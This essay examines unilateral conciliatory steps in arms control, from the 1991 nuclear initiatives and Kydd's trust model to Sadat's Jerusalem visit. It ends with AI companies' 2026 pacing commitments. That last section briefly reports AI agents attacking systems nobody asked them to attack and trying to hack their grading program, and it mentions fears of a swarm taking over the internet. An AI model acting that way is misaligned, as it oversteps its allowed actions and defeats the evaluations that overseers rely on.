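The initiatives had no inspections, agreed count of weapons or definitions. In October 1991 the two governments agreed to send each other progress reports, but the Russian reports grew less informative until the exchange stopped. Many American observers assumed that "central storage" meant depots far from the troops. But Koch thinks it meant that a directorate of the Defence Ministry, rather than the army or navy, took charge of the warheads, which could leave them close to the units that would use them.

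Warheads for the ground forces are the main point of dispute, because Gorbachev and Yeltsin had both promised to eliminate them. In November 2003 the general in charge of Russia's missile troops and artillery told reporters that his troops still trained to use nuclear weapons. In October 2004, after the American official Stephen Rademaker raised doubts, the Defence Ministry announced that Russia had met its obligations by dismantling the warheads of its ground-based tactical missiles. The State Department replied that Russia had kept its pledges "for the most part", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Debate Tactical Nuclear Arms*.

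In 2020 the American government took a harder view, concluding that Russia no longer felt bound by the pledge on ground forces. The main reason was that Russia had kept short-range missiles that could carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, including the newer Iskander. In 2018 Russia's Foreign Ministry had replied to an earlier accusation by saying that Russia had cut its tactical weapons by 75 percent and that the initiatives were still "relevant". A State Department report issued after the 2020 finding said that Russia was meeting its commitments under the initiatives, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*. The two findings are hard to reconcile, since Russia had not given up the Iskander.

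Russia clearly made deep cuts. The State Department now puts its tactical arsenal at 1,000 to 2,000 warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* (2025). Even if the Soviet stock was only 12,000 in 1991 and Russia has 2,000 today, the arsenal has shrunk by 83 percent. Some of the decline may be unrelated to the pledges, because old warheads wear out and Russia had little money to replace them in the 1990s. The uncertainty is mostly about which kinds of weapon Russia kept, which foreign governments can judge only from their own intelligence.

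The American officials and experts whom Koch interviewed all regarded the initiatives as a success, because the United States had been willing to make its cuts alone and lost nothing it wanted to keep. A treaty with inspectors would have been better, but there was no time to write one before the Soviet Union broke up. Afterwards Russia lost interest in limiting these weapons, which it came to see as compensation for NATO's stronger conventional forces. In 2005 it told the United States that it would not discuss them further until American bombs left Europe.

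Because there was no treaty, the pledges also weakened as circumstances changed. The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2023) uses "violation" only for breaches of legal obligations and "adherence" for political pledges. Several Russian officials have denied that the initiatives still bind their country, and many reportedly resent them as a reminder of a time when it was weak. In 2005 Russia said that all its tactical weapons were on its own soil, but it has since announced that it has deployed some in Belarus, one of the three republics that sent theirs back in 1992.

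### The pledge not to shoot down satellites

Thirty years after Bush's speech, the United States tried a unilateral pledge again, this time while relations were getting worse. On 15 November 2021 Russia fired a missile at one of its own dead satellites, Cosmos 1408, and broke it into more than 1,500 pieces large enough to track. The crew of the International Space Station, which included Russians, had to shelter. China had destroyed one of its own satellites in the same way in 2007, the United States in 2008 and India in 2019.

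On 18 April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct "destructive, direct-ascent" tests of anti-satellite missiles and wanted this commitment to become an international norm. A direct-ascent missile climbs from the Earth's surface or an aircraft and hits its target without entering orbit. The pledge had no end date, and unlike Kennedy's 1963 promise, it did not depend on what other states did.

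The pledge was narrowly worded. The United States could still develop and deploy anti-satellite missiles, use them in war, and test them against an empty point in space. It could also test other anti-satellite weapons, such as lasers, jammers and satellites that attack other satellites. The missile defence interceptor it used in 2008 could still reach satellites in low orbits. Since the United States had no known plans for another destructive test, it gave up little by making the pledge.

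The narrow wording made the pledge easy to check. Early-warning satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, and destroying a satellite leaves a cloud of fragments that can stay in orbit for years. Military radars in several countries, and some private companies, track pieces the size of a fist or larger and can trace them back to the moment of the collision. As with the test-ban treaty of 1963, no inspector has to visit anyone's territory. A missile that deliberately misses its target, which the pledge did not cover, leaves no debris, and foreign observers could easily mistake it for an ordinary missile test.

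Canada joined in May 2022, and New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain, South Korea, Switzerland, Australia and France followed by the end of the year. By the end of 2023, 37 states had made the pledge, including every member of the European Union. On 7 December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted by 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, for a non-binding resolution calling on all states to do the same. Russia and China voted against it, and India abstained.

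Russian and Chinese diplomats argued that the United States was asking others to give up tests it no longer needed, while it kept the weapons. Eisenhower and Reagan had made a similar complaint about Soviet test halts. Russia and China wanted a binding treaty against placing weapons in space, which they had first proposed in 2008. American officials objected that the draft included no means of verification and would not restrict ground-based missiles, which Russia and China had already tested. Each side proposed to ban what worried it most about the other. A UN working group on threats in space discussed both ideas but ended in September 2023 without an agreed report.

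Of the four countries that have destroyed a satellite with a missile, only the United States has pledged not to conduct destructive tests of such missiles. Canada and New Zealand made the same pledge, but they had no such missiles, so they gave up nothing that Russia or China feared. The pledge needed reciprocation from rivals, and so far neither Russia nor China has made it.

The allied pledges may still be useful for other reasons. Japan, France and South Korea could build these weapons, so their promises make it less likely that more countries will start testing them. The 1963 treaty had a similar effect on some signatories that had no bomb. A vote of 155 to 9 also adds pressure from world opinion, as Osgood wanted, though such pressure was not enough to persuade Reagan in 1986.

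It is tempting to count the absence of new tests as a tacit reply. Neither Russia nor China is known to have destroyed a satellite with a missile in the three years after Harris's speech. Such tests were always rare, though. China, India and Russia carried out three between them in the 15 years from 2007 to 2021, or one every five years. If they went on at that rate regardless of the pledge, the chance of seeing none in three years would be

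*e*^(−3/5) ≈ 0.55

A quiet period of that length was more likely than not even if the pledge had no influence at all.

The pledge did not cover nuclear weapons in orbit, which became a concern in 2024 when American officials said that Russia was planning to launch a satellite armed with one. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already bans them. When the United States and Japan asked the Security Council that April to reaffirm the ban, Russia vetoed the resolution and China abstained.

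### Attempts to revive GRIT

Osgood's method came back into discussion in the 2010s. In a Belfer Center article on the fiftieth anniversary of Kennedy's speech, in June 2013, Matthew Bunn proposed that President Barack Obama take a substantial unilateral step to break the deadlock over Iran's nuclear programme, and promise more if Iran responded. He argued that informal steps would matter more in future because a divided Senate was unlikely to approve new treaties.

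Obama did not make a public opening concession of that kind. American and Iranian diplomats were already meeting secretly in Oman, and in November 2013 Iran and six powers agreed on an interim deal in which Iran limited its uranium enrichment and the others eased some sanctions. The steps in the deal were limited and reversible, as Osgood would have wanted, but the two sides negotiated them in advance and took them together. A fuller agreement followed in 2015, and President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from it in 2018.

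Iran then used something like Osgood's method in reverse. It stayed within the limits for about a year, then from mid-2019 exceeded them in announced stages, offering to return to them if it received the promised economic benefits. The benefits did not come, and in 2022 Iran was still expanding enrichment.

In a 2021 article, Bidgood proposed GRIT as a way for the United States and Russia to return to nuclear talks. She expected the pandemic to force cuts in military budgets, which would make self-restraint easier to accept, and thought unilateral steps would suit countries with different kinds of forces better than a treaty with equal limits. The budget cuts did not happen. The two governments held talks on strategic stability, but these stopped in January 2022, a month before Russia invaded Ukraine.

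Three months into the war in Ukraine, Marc Pilisuk, whose students had played disarmament games in the 1960s, suggested GRIT again. His Peace Magazine article *Escalation or Reconciliation* listed possible first steps, including less hostile language, a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, safe passage for civilians and a gradual easing of sanctions. Western governments adopted no such programme. Osgood had considered two rivals who each controlled what they gave up. This case was harder because Ukraine would have borne much of the risk if Russia had taken the concessions and continued the war. President Vladimir Putin also ruled out arms control talks while the United States was arming Ukraine.

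In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the main limits of New START after it expired, if the United States did too. The 2010 treaty capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and was due to expire on 5 February 2026. Putin had suspended Russia's participation in 2023, ending inspections and exchanges of data. In January 2025 the State Department had reported that it could not certify Russian compliance and that Russia might already have gone slightly over the warhead limit.

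New START expired without a replacement. Christopher Yeaw, the State Department official responsible for arms control, said afterwards that he knew of no informal agreement to keep the limits and that the decision was still the president's, according to *No 'Gentlemen's Agreement' With Russia on Maintaining New START Limits*. Neither country had shown signs of deploying more warheads by then, but neither had inspectors in the other to confirm this.

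## What a conciliatory step must cost to be believed

Putin's 2025 offer to keep to the New START limits would have required little sacrifice from Russia, so a government could have made it whether it wanted to end the race or planned to break the limits later. Osgood's small first steps have the same weakness, because a step that is safe for an honest government is often safe for a dishonest one too.

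In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Robert Jervis compared the deterrence and spiral readings of an arms race and argued that the right policy for one does harm if the other is true. A government therefore needs evidence of its rival's motives, and a peaceful rival can supply it through costly signals, which a hostile state would be reluctant to copy.

### Security seekers and exploiters

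Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, turned this problem into a game, and he developed it in his 2005 book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. Each player is one of two kinds. A security seeker prefers mutual restraint to taking advantage of the other's restraint, and an exploiter prefers taking advantage. Players know their own kind but not the other's. These payoffs fit the description:

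| Outcome | Security seeker | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 2 |
| It races while the other restrains | 2 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It restrains while the other races | 0 | 0 |

An exploiter's payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma, so in a single round it always races. A seeker does best by doing whatever the other side does. If it assigns probability *p* to the other side being a seeker who will restrain, its average payoff is 3*p* from restraint and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing. Restraint is better only if *p* is above one half.

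Kydd calls this probability trust. Two seekers who each put it at 0.4 will race against each other, although both would rather stop.

### How much a step reveals

Suppose that A starts with trust of 0.4 and B then takes a conciliatory step. A believes that 90 percent of seekers and 30 percent of exploiters in B's position would have taken it. Bayes' rule gives A's new level of trust:

0.4 × 0.9 / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3) ≈ 0.67

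A now has enough trust to restrain itself. But if 80 percent of exploiters would have taken the step, A's trust rises only to 0.43 and A keeps racing.

How much A learns depends on the ratio between the two percentages, which is 3 for the first step and about 1.1 for the second. If seekers and exploiters would make a sacrifice equally often, the ratio is 1 and A learns nothing from the sacrifice, however large it is.

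Osgood relied on a series of steps more than on any single one, and the arithmetic partly supports him. Two steps with a ratio of 1.5 each raise A's trust from 0.4 to 0.5 and then to 0.6. Four steps as weak as the one that 80 percent of exploiters would take would still raise it from 0.4 to above 0.5.

This calculation assumes that each step is a fresh test, so that an exploiter who took the first step is no more likely than any other to take the second. The assumption fails if exploiters are patient. Suppose 90 percent of seekers and 60 percent of exploiters take the first step, and all of them then take every later small step. A's trust rises to 0.5 after the first step and stays there, even after ten steps. If exploiters take the first step as often as seekers do, A's trust stays at 0.4 throughout.

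An exploiter can also gain by copying the other side's restraint. It gets 2 points from each round of mutual restraint and only 1 from each round of racing, so it does better by cooperating while it waits for a concession worth exploiting.

### Kydd's reply

Kydd's answer is to make the first step large enough that copying it brings no gain. His model has two rounds. The second has the payoffs in the table, and the first has the same payoffs multiplied by *s*, the stakes of the first step. If *s* is 0.1, the first round is a minor exchange before a settlement with ten times the stakes.

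Suppose that seekers restrain in the first round and exploiters race, and that everyone expects this. An exploiter who copies the seekers gives up *s* points in the first round, whichever kind of rival it meets. In return, if the rival is a seeker, the exploiter wins its trust and can cheat it in the second round, earning 3 instead of 1. With a level of trust *t*, that prospect is worth 2*t*. An exploiter will not copy if

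*s* > 2*t*

A seeker who restrains in the first round gains *s* if the rival is a seeker and loses *s* if it is an exploiter. If the rival is a seeker, it also gains 2 points in the second round, because the two can then stop racing. For trust below one half, the seeker will take the risk if

*s* < 2*t* / (1 − 2*t*)

The first step has to fall between these limits:

| Trust at the start | Smallest step that exploiters will not copy | Largest step that seekers will risk |
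|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

A conciliatory step must be risky enough that an exploiter would not take it, but not so risky that a genuine security seeker would refuse it too. Such a step always exists, because both run the same risk by restraining themselves, but only the exploiter also gives up an advantage it wants. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, quote Kydd's conclusion that genuine security seekers can reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with".

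The model partly supports Osgood, since it also implies that deep mistrust calls for a small beginning. An exploiter that expects to meet mostly other exploiters has little hope of cheating anyone later, so even a modest sacrifice deters it from making the same gesture. A companion article, *Overcoming Mistrust* (Kydd 2000), also showed that small first gestures can build trust in a game with many players.

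At a moderate trust level of 0.4, however, the first step in the model must be worth at least four fifths of the final settlement, far more than Osgood would have risked. Exploiters sometimes copy a smaller step, so the other side learns less from it. If trust is above one half, the other side learns nothing from a small first step, because both kinds take it and the exploiters cheat afterwards.

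### Montgomery's objection

Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, doubted that states often find a step that is both safe and convincing. Building on Jervis's account of when the security dilemma is mild, he argued that when defence has the advantage, aggressive states buy defensive weapons too. Buying them therefore proves little, and a state must make large concessions to show that it is peaceful. Montgomery concluded that a state can reveal its motives without endangering itself only if neither attack nor defence has the advantage and offensive weapons can be told apart from defensive ones. He illustrated this with the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War, Khrushchev's troop cuts and Gorbachev's arms policies.

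Kydd and Montgomery disagree less than they seem to, because the range of first steps that work in the model narrows as trust falls. When trust is 0.1, the first step must be worth between 20 and 25 percent of the final settlement. No government can measure a troop withdrawal that precisely against a settlement nobody has negotiated, and noise makes it even harder to choose a step within that range.

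In Kydd's model both sides move at once, so an exploiter who restrains itself may be passing up a chance to cheat a seeker. Osgood's initiator restrains itself while its rival is still racing. It gets 0 instead of 1 for that round whether it is a seeker or an exploiter, so the rival cannot tell from the loss alone which it is. A unilateral step is more convincing if the initiator gives up something that mainly an exploiter would want, as the Soviet Union did in its 1988 cuts by removing the forces best suited to a surprise attack.

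### Testing the model on students

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, at Purdue University. The payoffs were proportional to those in the table above, with each point worth about 33 cents. A computer paired the players at random and told each player their own kind and the chance that their partner was a seeker, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The stakes of the first round varied from 0.2 to 2 times those of the second. Between the rounds, players guessed their partner's kind, earned 50 cents if they were right, and reported how confident they were.

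The results went in the direction Kydd predicted. Seekers made up less than 60 percent of the players who restrained in the first round at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 percent at the highest. Players' trust also rose more after they saw a partner restrain at high stakes. Pairs of seekers were most likely to restrain together in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

But seekers cooperated much less than the model predicted. When a player had a two-thirds chance of meeting a seeker, the model predicted that every pair of seekers would show restraint in the second round, but at most 54 percent did. When the chance was one third, 60 to 80 percent of these pairs failed to cooperate even at intermediate stakes. The results did not support Kydd's claim that initial mistrust need not matter.

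Excessive pessimism seems to have been part of the reason. When restraint would have been the better choice, seekers still raced in the first round 43 percent of the time. In one condition, restraint earned an average of 91 cents, compared with 65 cents for racing. Seekers who raced also gained less trust when their partner showed restraint. They guessed their partner's kind correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for seekers who showed restraint.

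Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that students may be worse at this than diplomats. The players also could not explain their moves, while Osgood's initiator announces each step and its purpose. Pilisuk and Skolnick found in 1968 that truthful announcements made a conciliatory strategy more effective, so the Purdue experiment may understate what GRIT could achieve.

Pessimists and optimists can also disagree about how costly a step is. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) challenged the assumption that the meaning of a costly signal is self-evident, and found that such signals can push people's beliefs further apart. In the worked example, two officials start with the same trust and see the same step. One thinks 30 percent of exploiters would take it and ends up with trust of 0.67. The other thinks 80 percent would, and ends up at 0.43. Osgood's "psycho-logic" would predict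 that someone who already dislikes the rival will choose the higher percentage.

### Why honest governments hold back

In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, Yoder (2026) argued that states find it harder to show that they are peaceful than that they are willing to fight. A leader who publicly threatens war will look weak if he backs down. This gives a bluffer a reason not to make the threat, but a determined leader loses nothing by making it, because he intends to carry it out. Theorists call making such a threat tying one's hands.

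Promises of restraint bind a leader less than threats do. Hawkish voters are unlikely to punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, and experiments have found that voters punish a broken promise less than an empty threat, or not at all. This is a problem for Osgood's advice to announce each step publicly. The announcement still exposes the initiator to judgment abroad, but it may do little to stop a dishonest government from making the promise.

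Governments can instead reassure a rival by giving something up in advance, for example by cutting forces or staying out of territory they could easily take. These acts weaken honest governments too, against other enemies as well as the rival. If honest governments therefore take only small steps, exploiters can easily copy them.

A change in the balance of power makes the signal harder to interpret. A rising state that plans to exploit others later has a strong reason to cooperate while it is weak, to avoid provoking opposition too early. Yoder gives the example of China in the early 2000s, when American observers could learn little from its cooperation about what it would do with more power. Observers can also mistake a state with compatible aims for a hostile one. In the late nineteenth century, Britain could not easily tell whether the protectionist United States opposed an open world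 economy or was simply leaving Britain to maintain one.

Bowen (2021), in *Getting Your Message Across*, proposed a different test of sincerity, based on whether leaders risk their own political position. On this view, a signal convinces foreign officials when it goes against a powerful group at home, such as the army, because the leader will suffer personally if it fails. Bowen examined nine Soviet attempts to reassure the United States and found support for the theory. Bowen classified the American assessment as correct for the troop cuts of 1960 and 1988 and incorrect for those of 1956. The theory would explain why similar cuts can convince on one occasion and not on another.

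### The Soviet withdrawal from Austria

The Austrian State Treaty of 1955 is a good test of whether a large concession can persuade a sceptical rival. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had occupied Austria since the Second World War. After Stalin died in 1953, Soviet leaders began with small steps. According to *The Anglo-American Powers and Austrian Neutrality 1953-1955* (1992), they ended censorship and returned some of the formerly German property they had taken over. The new Austrian chancellor, Julius Raab, praised these measures and warned his countrymen not to twist the tail of the Russian bear in their garden.

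In a speech in April 1953, Eisenhower named a Soviet signature on an Austrian treaty as one of the deeds that would show Soviet sincerity. Early in 1955 the Soviet Union stopped insisting that a settlement for Germany come first, and in April it negotiated directly with Austrian Chancellor Raab's government. The four powers signed the treaty in Vienna on 15 May. Their troops then left, and on 26 October the Austrian parliament passed a law making the country neutral, according to *The U.S. and the Making of the Austrian State Treaty (1946–1955)*.

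*Crisis prevention and the Austrian State Treaty* (Larson, 1987) draws on Osgood, Lindskold and Axelrod to examine the treaty as a case in which the superpowers avoided a confrontation. The sequence resembles GRIT, with small steps leading to a larger one. In the larger step, the Soviet Union sacrificed land that its army had held for ten years and could not easily retake.

But an exploiter also had reasons to leave Austria. Western troops left too, and Soviet leaders had insisted on neutrality as a condition. *Hidden Hands and Cross-Purposes* (2012) calls the arrangement "a political quid pro quo", so it was not purely unilateral. Mueller's *A Good Example of Peaceful Coexistence?* describes how Soviet leaders also wanted to use Austria to advertise neutrality to other Western countries. West Germany, which joined NATO that month, was an obvious target. If 90 percent of seekers and 60 percent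 of exploiters would have made this bargain, an American official's trust should have risen only from 0.4 to 0.5.

Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the National Security Council on 19 May that Western toughness had produced the treaty. If that was true, the right response was more toughness. Bowen considers the American assessment of the treaty incorrect.

Eisenhower met the Soviet leaders in Geneva that July, but the thaw did not extend to arms. By May 1955 the two sides had been close to agreeing on the main terms of a disarmament treaty. In *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, Evangelista used declassified American documents to argue that the talks failed because the United States did not want an agreement at the time. Kydd's model does not include such a government, because both types of government in it prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. A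 government that prefers to race will not stop even if it is sure its rival is sincere.

The withdrawal was also a poor guide to how Soviet leaders would act elsewhere. The day before the signing, they had created the Warsaw Pact, which gave Soviet troops a new justification for staying in Hungary and Romania. In November 1956 those troops crushed the Hungarian uprising.

### Sadat in Jerusalem

President Anwar Sadat of Egypt took a bolder step without asking for any concession first. Arab governments had refused to negotiate with Israel face to face (Lowrie, 2023, *Sadat Becomes the First Arab Leader to Visit Israel*). Sadat flew to Jerusalem on 19 November 1977, spoke to the Israeli parliament and left on 21 November. He promised that there would be no more war and in effect recognised Israel.

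Smaller steps came first here too. Stein's *Origins and Diplomacy from the October 1973 War* recounts that Egypt signed agreements in January 1974 and September 1975 to separate its army from Israel's. Sadat had made gestures before that, but *Negotiating Arab Israeli Peace* reports that the American official Henry Kissinger did not find them clear enough to count as a serious offer. Historians still argue over whether Israel and the United States missed a chance for peace.

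Berenji (2020), in *Sadat and the Road to Jerusalem*, found that Sadat hoped to remove "psychological barriers" by responding directly to Israel's fears, so that its leaders would feel safe enough to trade land for peace. According to TIME's *Man of the Year*, he told a reporter on the plane that he wanted to knock down the "psychological wall" between the two countries. Osgood would have recognised the aim, though he had warned against opening with a sudden, large concession. Berenji explains why Sadat took the risk with prospect theory, which holds that people take greater risks to recover a loss than to make a gain, and Sadat had never accepted Egypt's loss of the Sinai peninsula to Israel in 1967.

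Arab governments treated Sadat as a pariah because of the visit, excluded Egypt from official meetings and moved the headquarters of the Arab League from Cairo to Tunis, according to the Washington Institute's *The Vindication of Sadat in the Arab World*. Egyptian soldiers who belonged to an Islamist group assassinated him in October 1981.

These sacrifices were unusually informative about Sadat's intentions. Egypt kept its whole army, so the visit did little to endanger its security if Israel gave nothing back. But an Egyptian president who was secretly planning another war would have needed the Arab allies whom Sadat was driving away. The visit would therefore have hurt a leader planning to exploit Israel much more than one seeking peace, as Kydd's argument requires. Sadat was also risking his own position, as Bowen's argument requires. Israelis still had reason to doubt him. Egypt had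 launched a surprise attack in 1973, and shortly before the visit the Israeli chief of staff warned publicly that it might be another deception.

Israel did not immediately respond with a step as large as Sadat's visit. Midway through the visit, neither Sadat nor the Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, had much reason to be pleased, according to the Wilson Center's *An American Journalist Looks Back*. The Camp David Accords took ten more months and President Jimmy Carter's mediation, and the peace treaty followed in March 1979. Israel returned the last of the Sinai in 1982, apart from a small disputed area. The visit changed what the two governments could discuss, but they still had to bargain over the terms.

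Sadat's success does not show that bold steps are generally better than small ones. *Accepting Risks and Making Bold Gestures*, Berenji's comparison of Sadat, Gorbachev and the Indian prime minister Atal Behari Vajpayee, finds that leaders chose bold gestures when they faced a hawkish rival government, found the rivalry expensive and saw negotiations stuck. Those conditions explain why a leader would take the risk better than they predict whether it will succeed.

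Vajpayee's journey to Lahore did not bring peace, at least at first. He travelled there by bus in February 1999 to meet Pakistan's prime minister, and the two signed a declaration on reducing the risk of nuclear war. By May India had discovered that Pakistani troops had crossed the line dividing Kashmir near Kargil, and the two countries fought there until July. The journey gave Pakistan good evidence of what Vajpayee wanted, but it did not protect India from a Pakistani army that had other plans.

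## Anthropic's slowdown steps of 2026 and the replies to them

Osgood wrote his rules for two governments, but AI companies face a similar choice. Each could develop its models more carefully if it slowed down, but fears that a rival would use the time to pull ahead. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, began to slow some of its work without waiting for an agreement, and called on other companies to do the same.

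### The July letter

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing the frontier means deliberately slowing, but not stopping, progress beyond the highest level of capability that AI models have reached. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" that pacing would need. The statement had more than 1,200 signatures the next day (Fortune, 2026) and 1,324 a few days later (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

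The signatories wanted governments to be able to slow AI down later, but none of them promised to slow anything now. They acknowledged that no company was in a position to ease off alone, a situation that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared to the prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. Anthropic and its main rival were therefore backing the same request six weeks before Anthropic took its first slowdown step.

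The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, responded to the letter with *How to pace the US frontier*. It took pacing to mean controlling when developers build AI above a specified level of capability, and suggested that starting with domestic US rules might be better than starting with an international agreement. Anthropic later applied a less strict standard of pacing to itself, because none of its own steps caps its models' capabilities.

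Amodei changed his position by signing. In January, he had argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that substantially slowing AI was not feasible because authoritarian governments would continue if companies in democracies held back. He allowed for a little more caution if export controls on computer chips kept those governments behind.

### The essay of 12 September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using AI to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within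 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

Amodei also addressed what anyone would do with the extra time from a pause, a question he thought had undermined the 2023 calls for one. The models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or launch cyberattacks in any serious way, so studying those dangers in them would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Current models give researchers plenty to study. He thought an extra year or two of work on alignment, which means making models behave as their developers intend, could greatly reduce the risk.

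His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access to its systems, much like an employee's. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that those governments comply.

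Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Amodei called on governments to require the other companies to do the same. Coordination between companies needed government help because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reported that Amodei wanted an American antitrust waiver for this coordination.

Letting evaluators in does not slow a company down, but Amodei put the step first because he thought nobody could verify a promise to go slower without people on the inside. Osgood had advised the opposite order, beginning with acts that needed little inspection and letting acceptance of inspectors grow from there. Amodei's order makes some sense because most of what matters at an AI company happens on its own computers, where outsiders cannot see it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary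 for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to become an embedded evaluator.

### The replies of September

Three rival executives replied to Amodei's essay the day it was published. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" but that the details needed work.

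Only Altman promised to act. In his post, which *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces, he called employee-like access for evaluators "a great idea, and we will do the same". A few days later he added that progress would stay rapid but should be slower than it could be, and that this would be worth the sacrifice.

The speed of the replies makes it doubtful that the essay caused the agreement. Altman wrote that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI "in recent weeks". According to the Associated Press report *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (ABC News, 2026), OpenAI had published its own call for national safety requirements days before the essay and said it would support slowing or stopping development when necessary. Musk had signed a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause. Politicians were also taking up the issue, with congressional elections seven weeks away. Similarly,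 Kennedy gave his June 1963 speech after private letters had already led to an agreement to hold talks.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed a coordinated slowdown. In a post late that night, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, it would show that they had staged a stunt for the elections or made "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules written that would protect them from competitors.

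Sacks had a point, because a company gives up nothing by asking for a law and waiting for it to pass. Anthropic announced larger steps of its own on 30 November, when the elections were over and Congress had passed no such law. The timing weakens the suspicion of an election stunt, although Anthropic could still benefit from rules that smaller competitors found expensive to follow.

### Evaluators and the White House accord

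The White House Accord on Super Intelligence gave the companies another reason to accept evaluators. In it, companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic had signed the accord by 15 October, when it published the update.

Anthropic kept its September promise first. In the same update, it announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. SecureBio and Accenture were also working as evaluators, and Anthropic was in early talks with several more organisations.

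According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six-person METR team had company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic could require METR to remove certain sensitive findings from what it published. Abdullahi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that the arrangement raised questions about how independent the oversight would be.

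Anthropic wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in a company they assess. It had already worked with METR on several reviews of its risk reports over the past year. METR would still face some pressure under such a rule, because it needs Anthropic's permission to work inside the company.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but judged that the arrangement fell short of what Altman had promised in September. He also noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. If OpenAI's account is complete, it signed the agreements more to keep its promise to the White House than to respond to Anthropic.

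### The steps of 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He then described what Anthropic was already doing on its own to show that it believed in these principles.

Under the speed limit, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei presented this as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported that the period could grow. For the law, he proposed an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified government agency could extend substantially.

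Anthropic had also delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of text and other data. Amodei said the company wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief could use to run a copy of it. No security incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if it was not satisfied by January.

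Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers, the programs that detect attempted misuse. The pause had delayed some launches. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. Weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research enough to meet the company's own threshold for concern.

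### How much 14 days would slow things down

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, thought the waiting period was close to worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposed that six more generations of models would take AI beyond human control, and that no progress happened during the waits. Six 14-day waits would then add 84 days, less than three months. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and he changed the 50 to 85 after reading the November essay.

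By the same arithmetic, which rests on Häggström's own assumptions, the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law could provide 360 to 540 days, roughly the "extra year or two" that Amodei wrote in September could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic's voluntary version would provide less than a quarter of that time.

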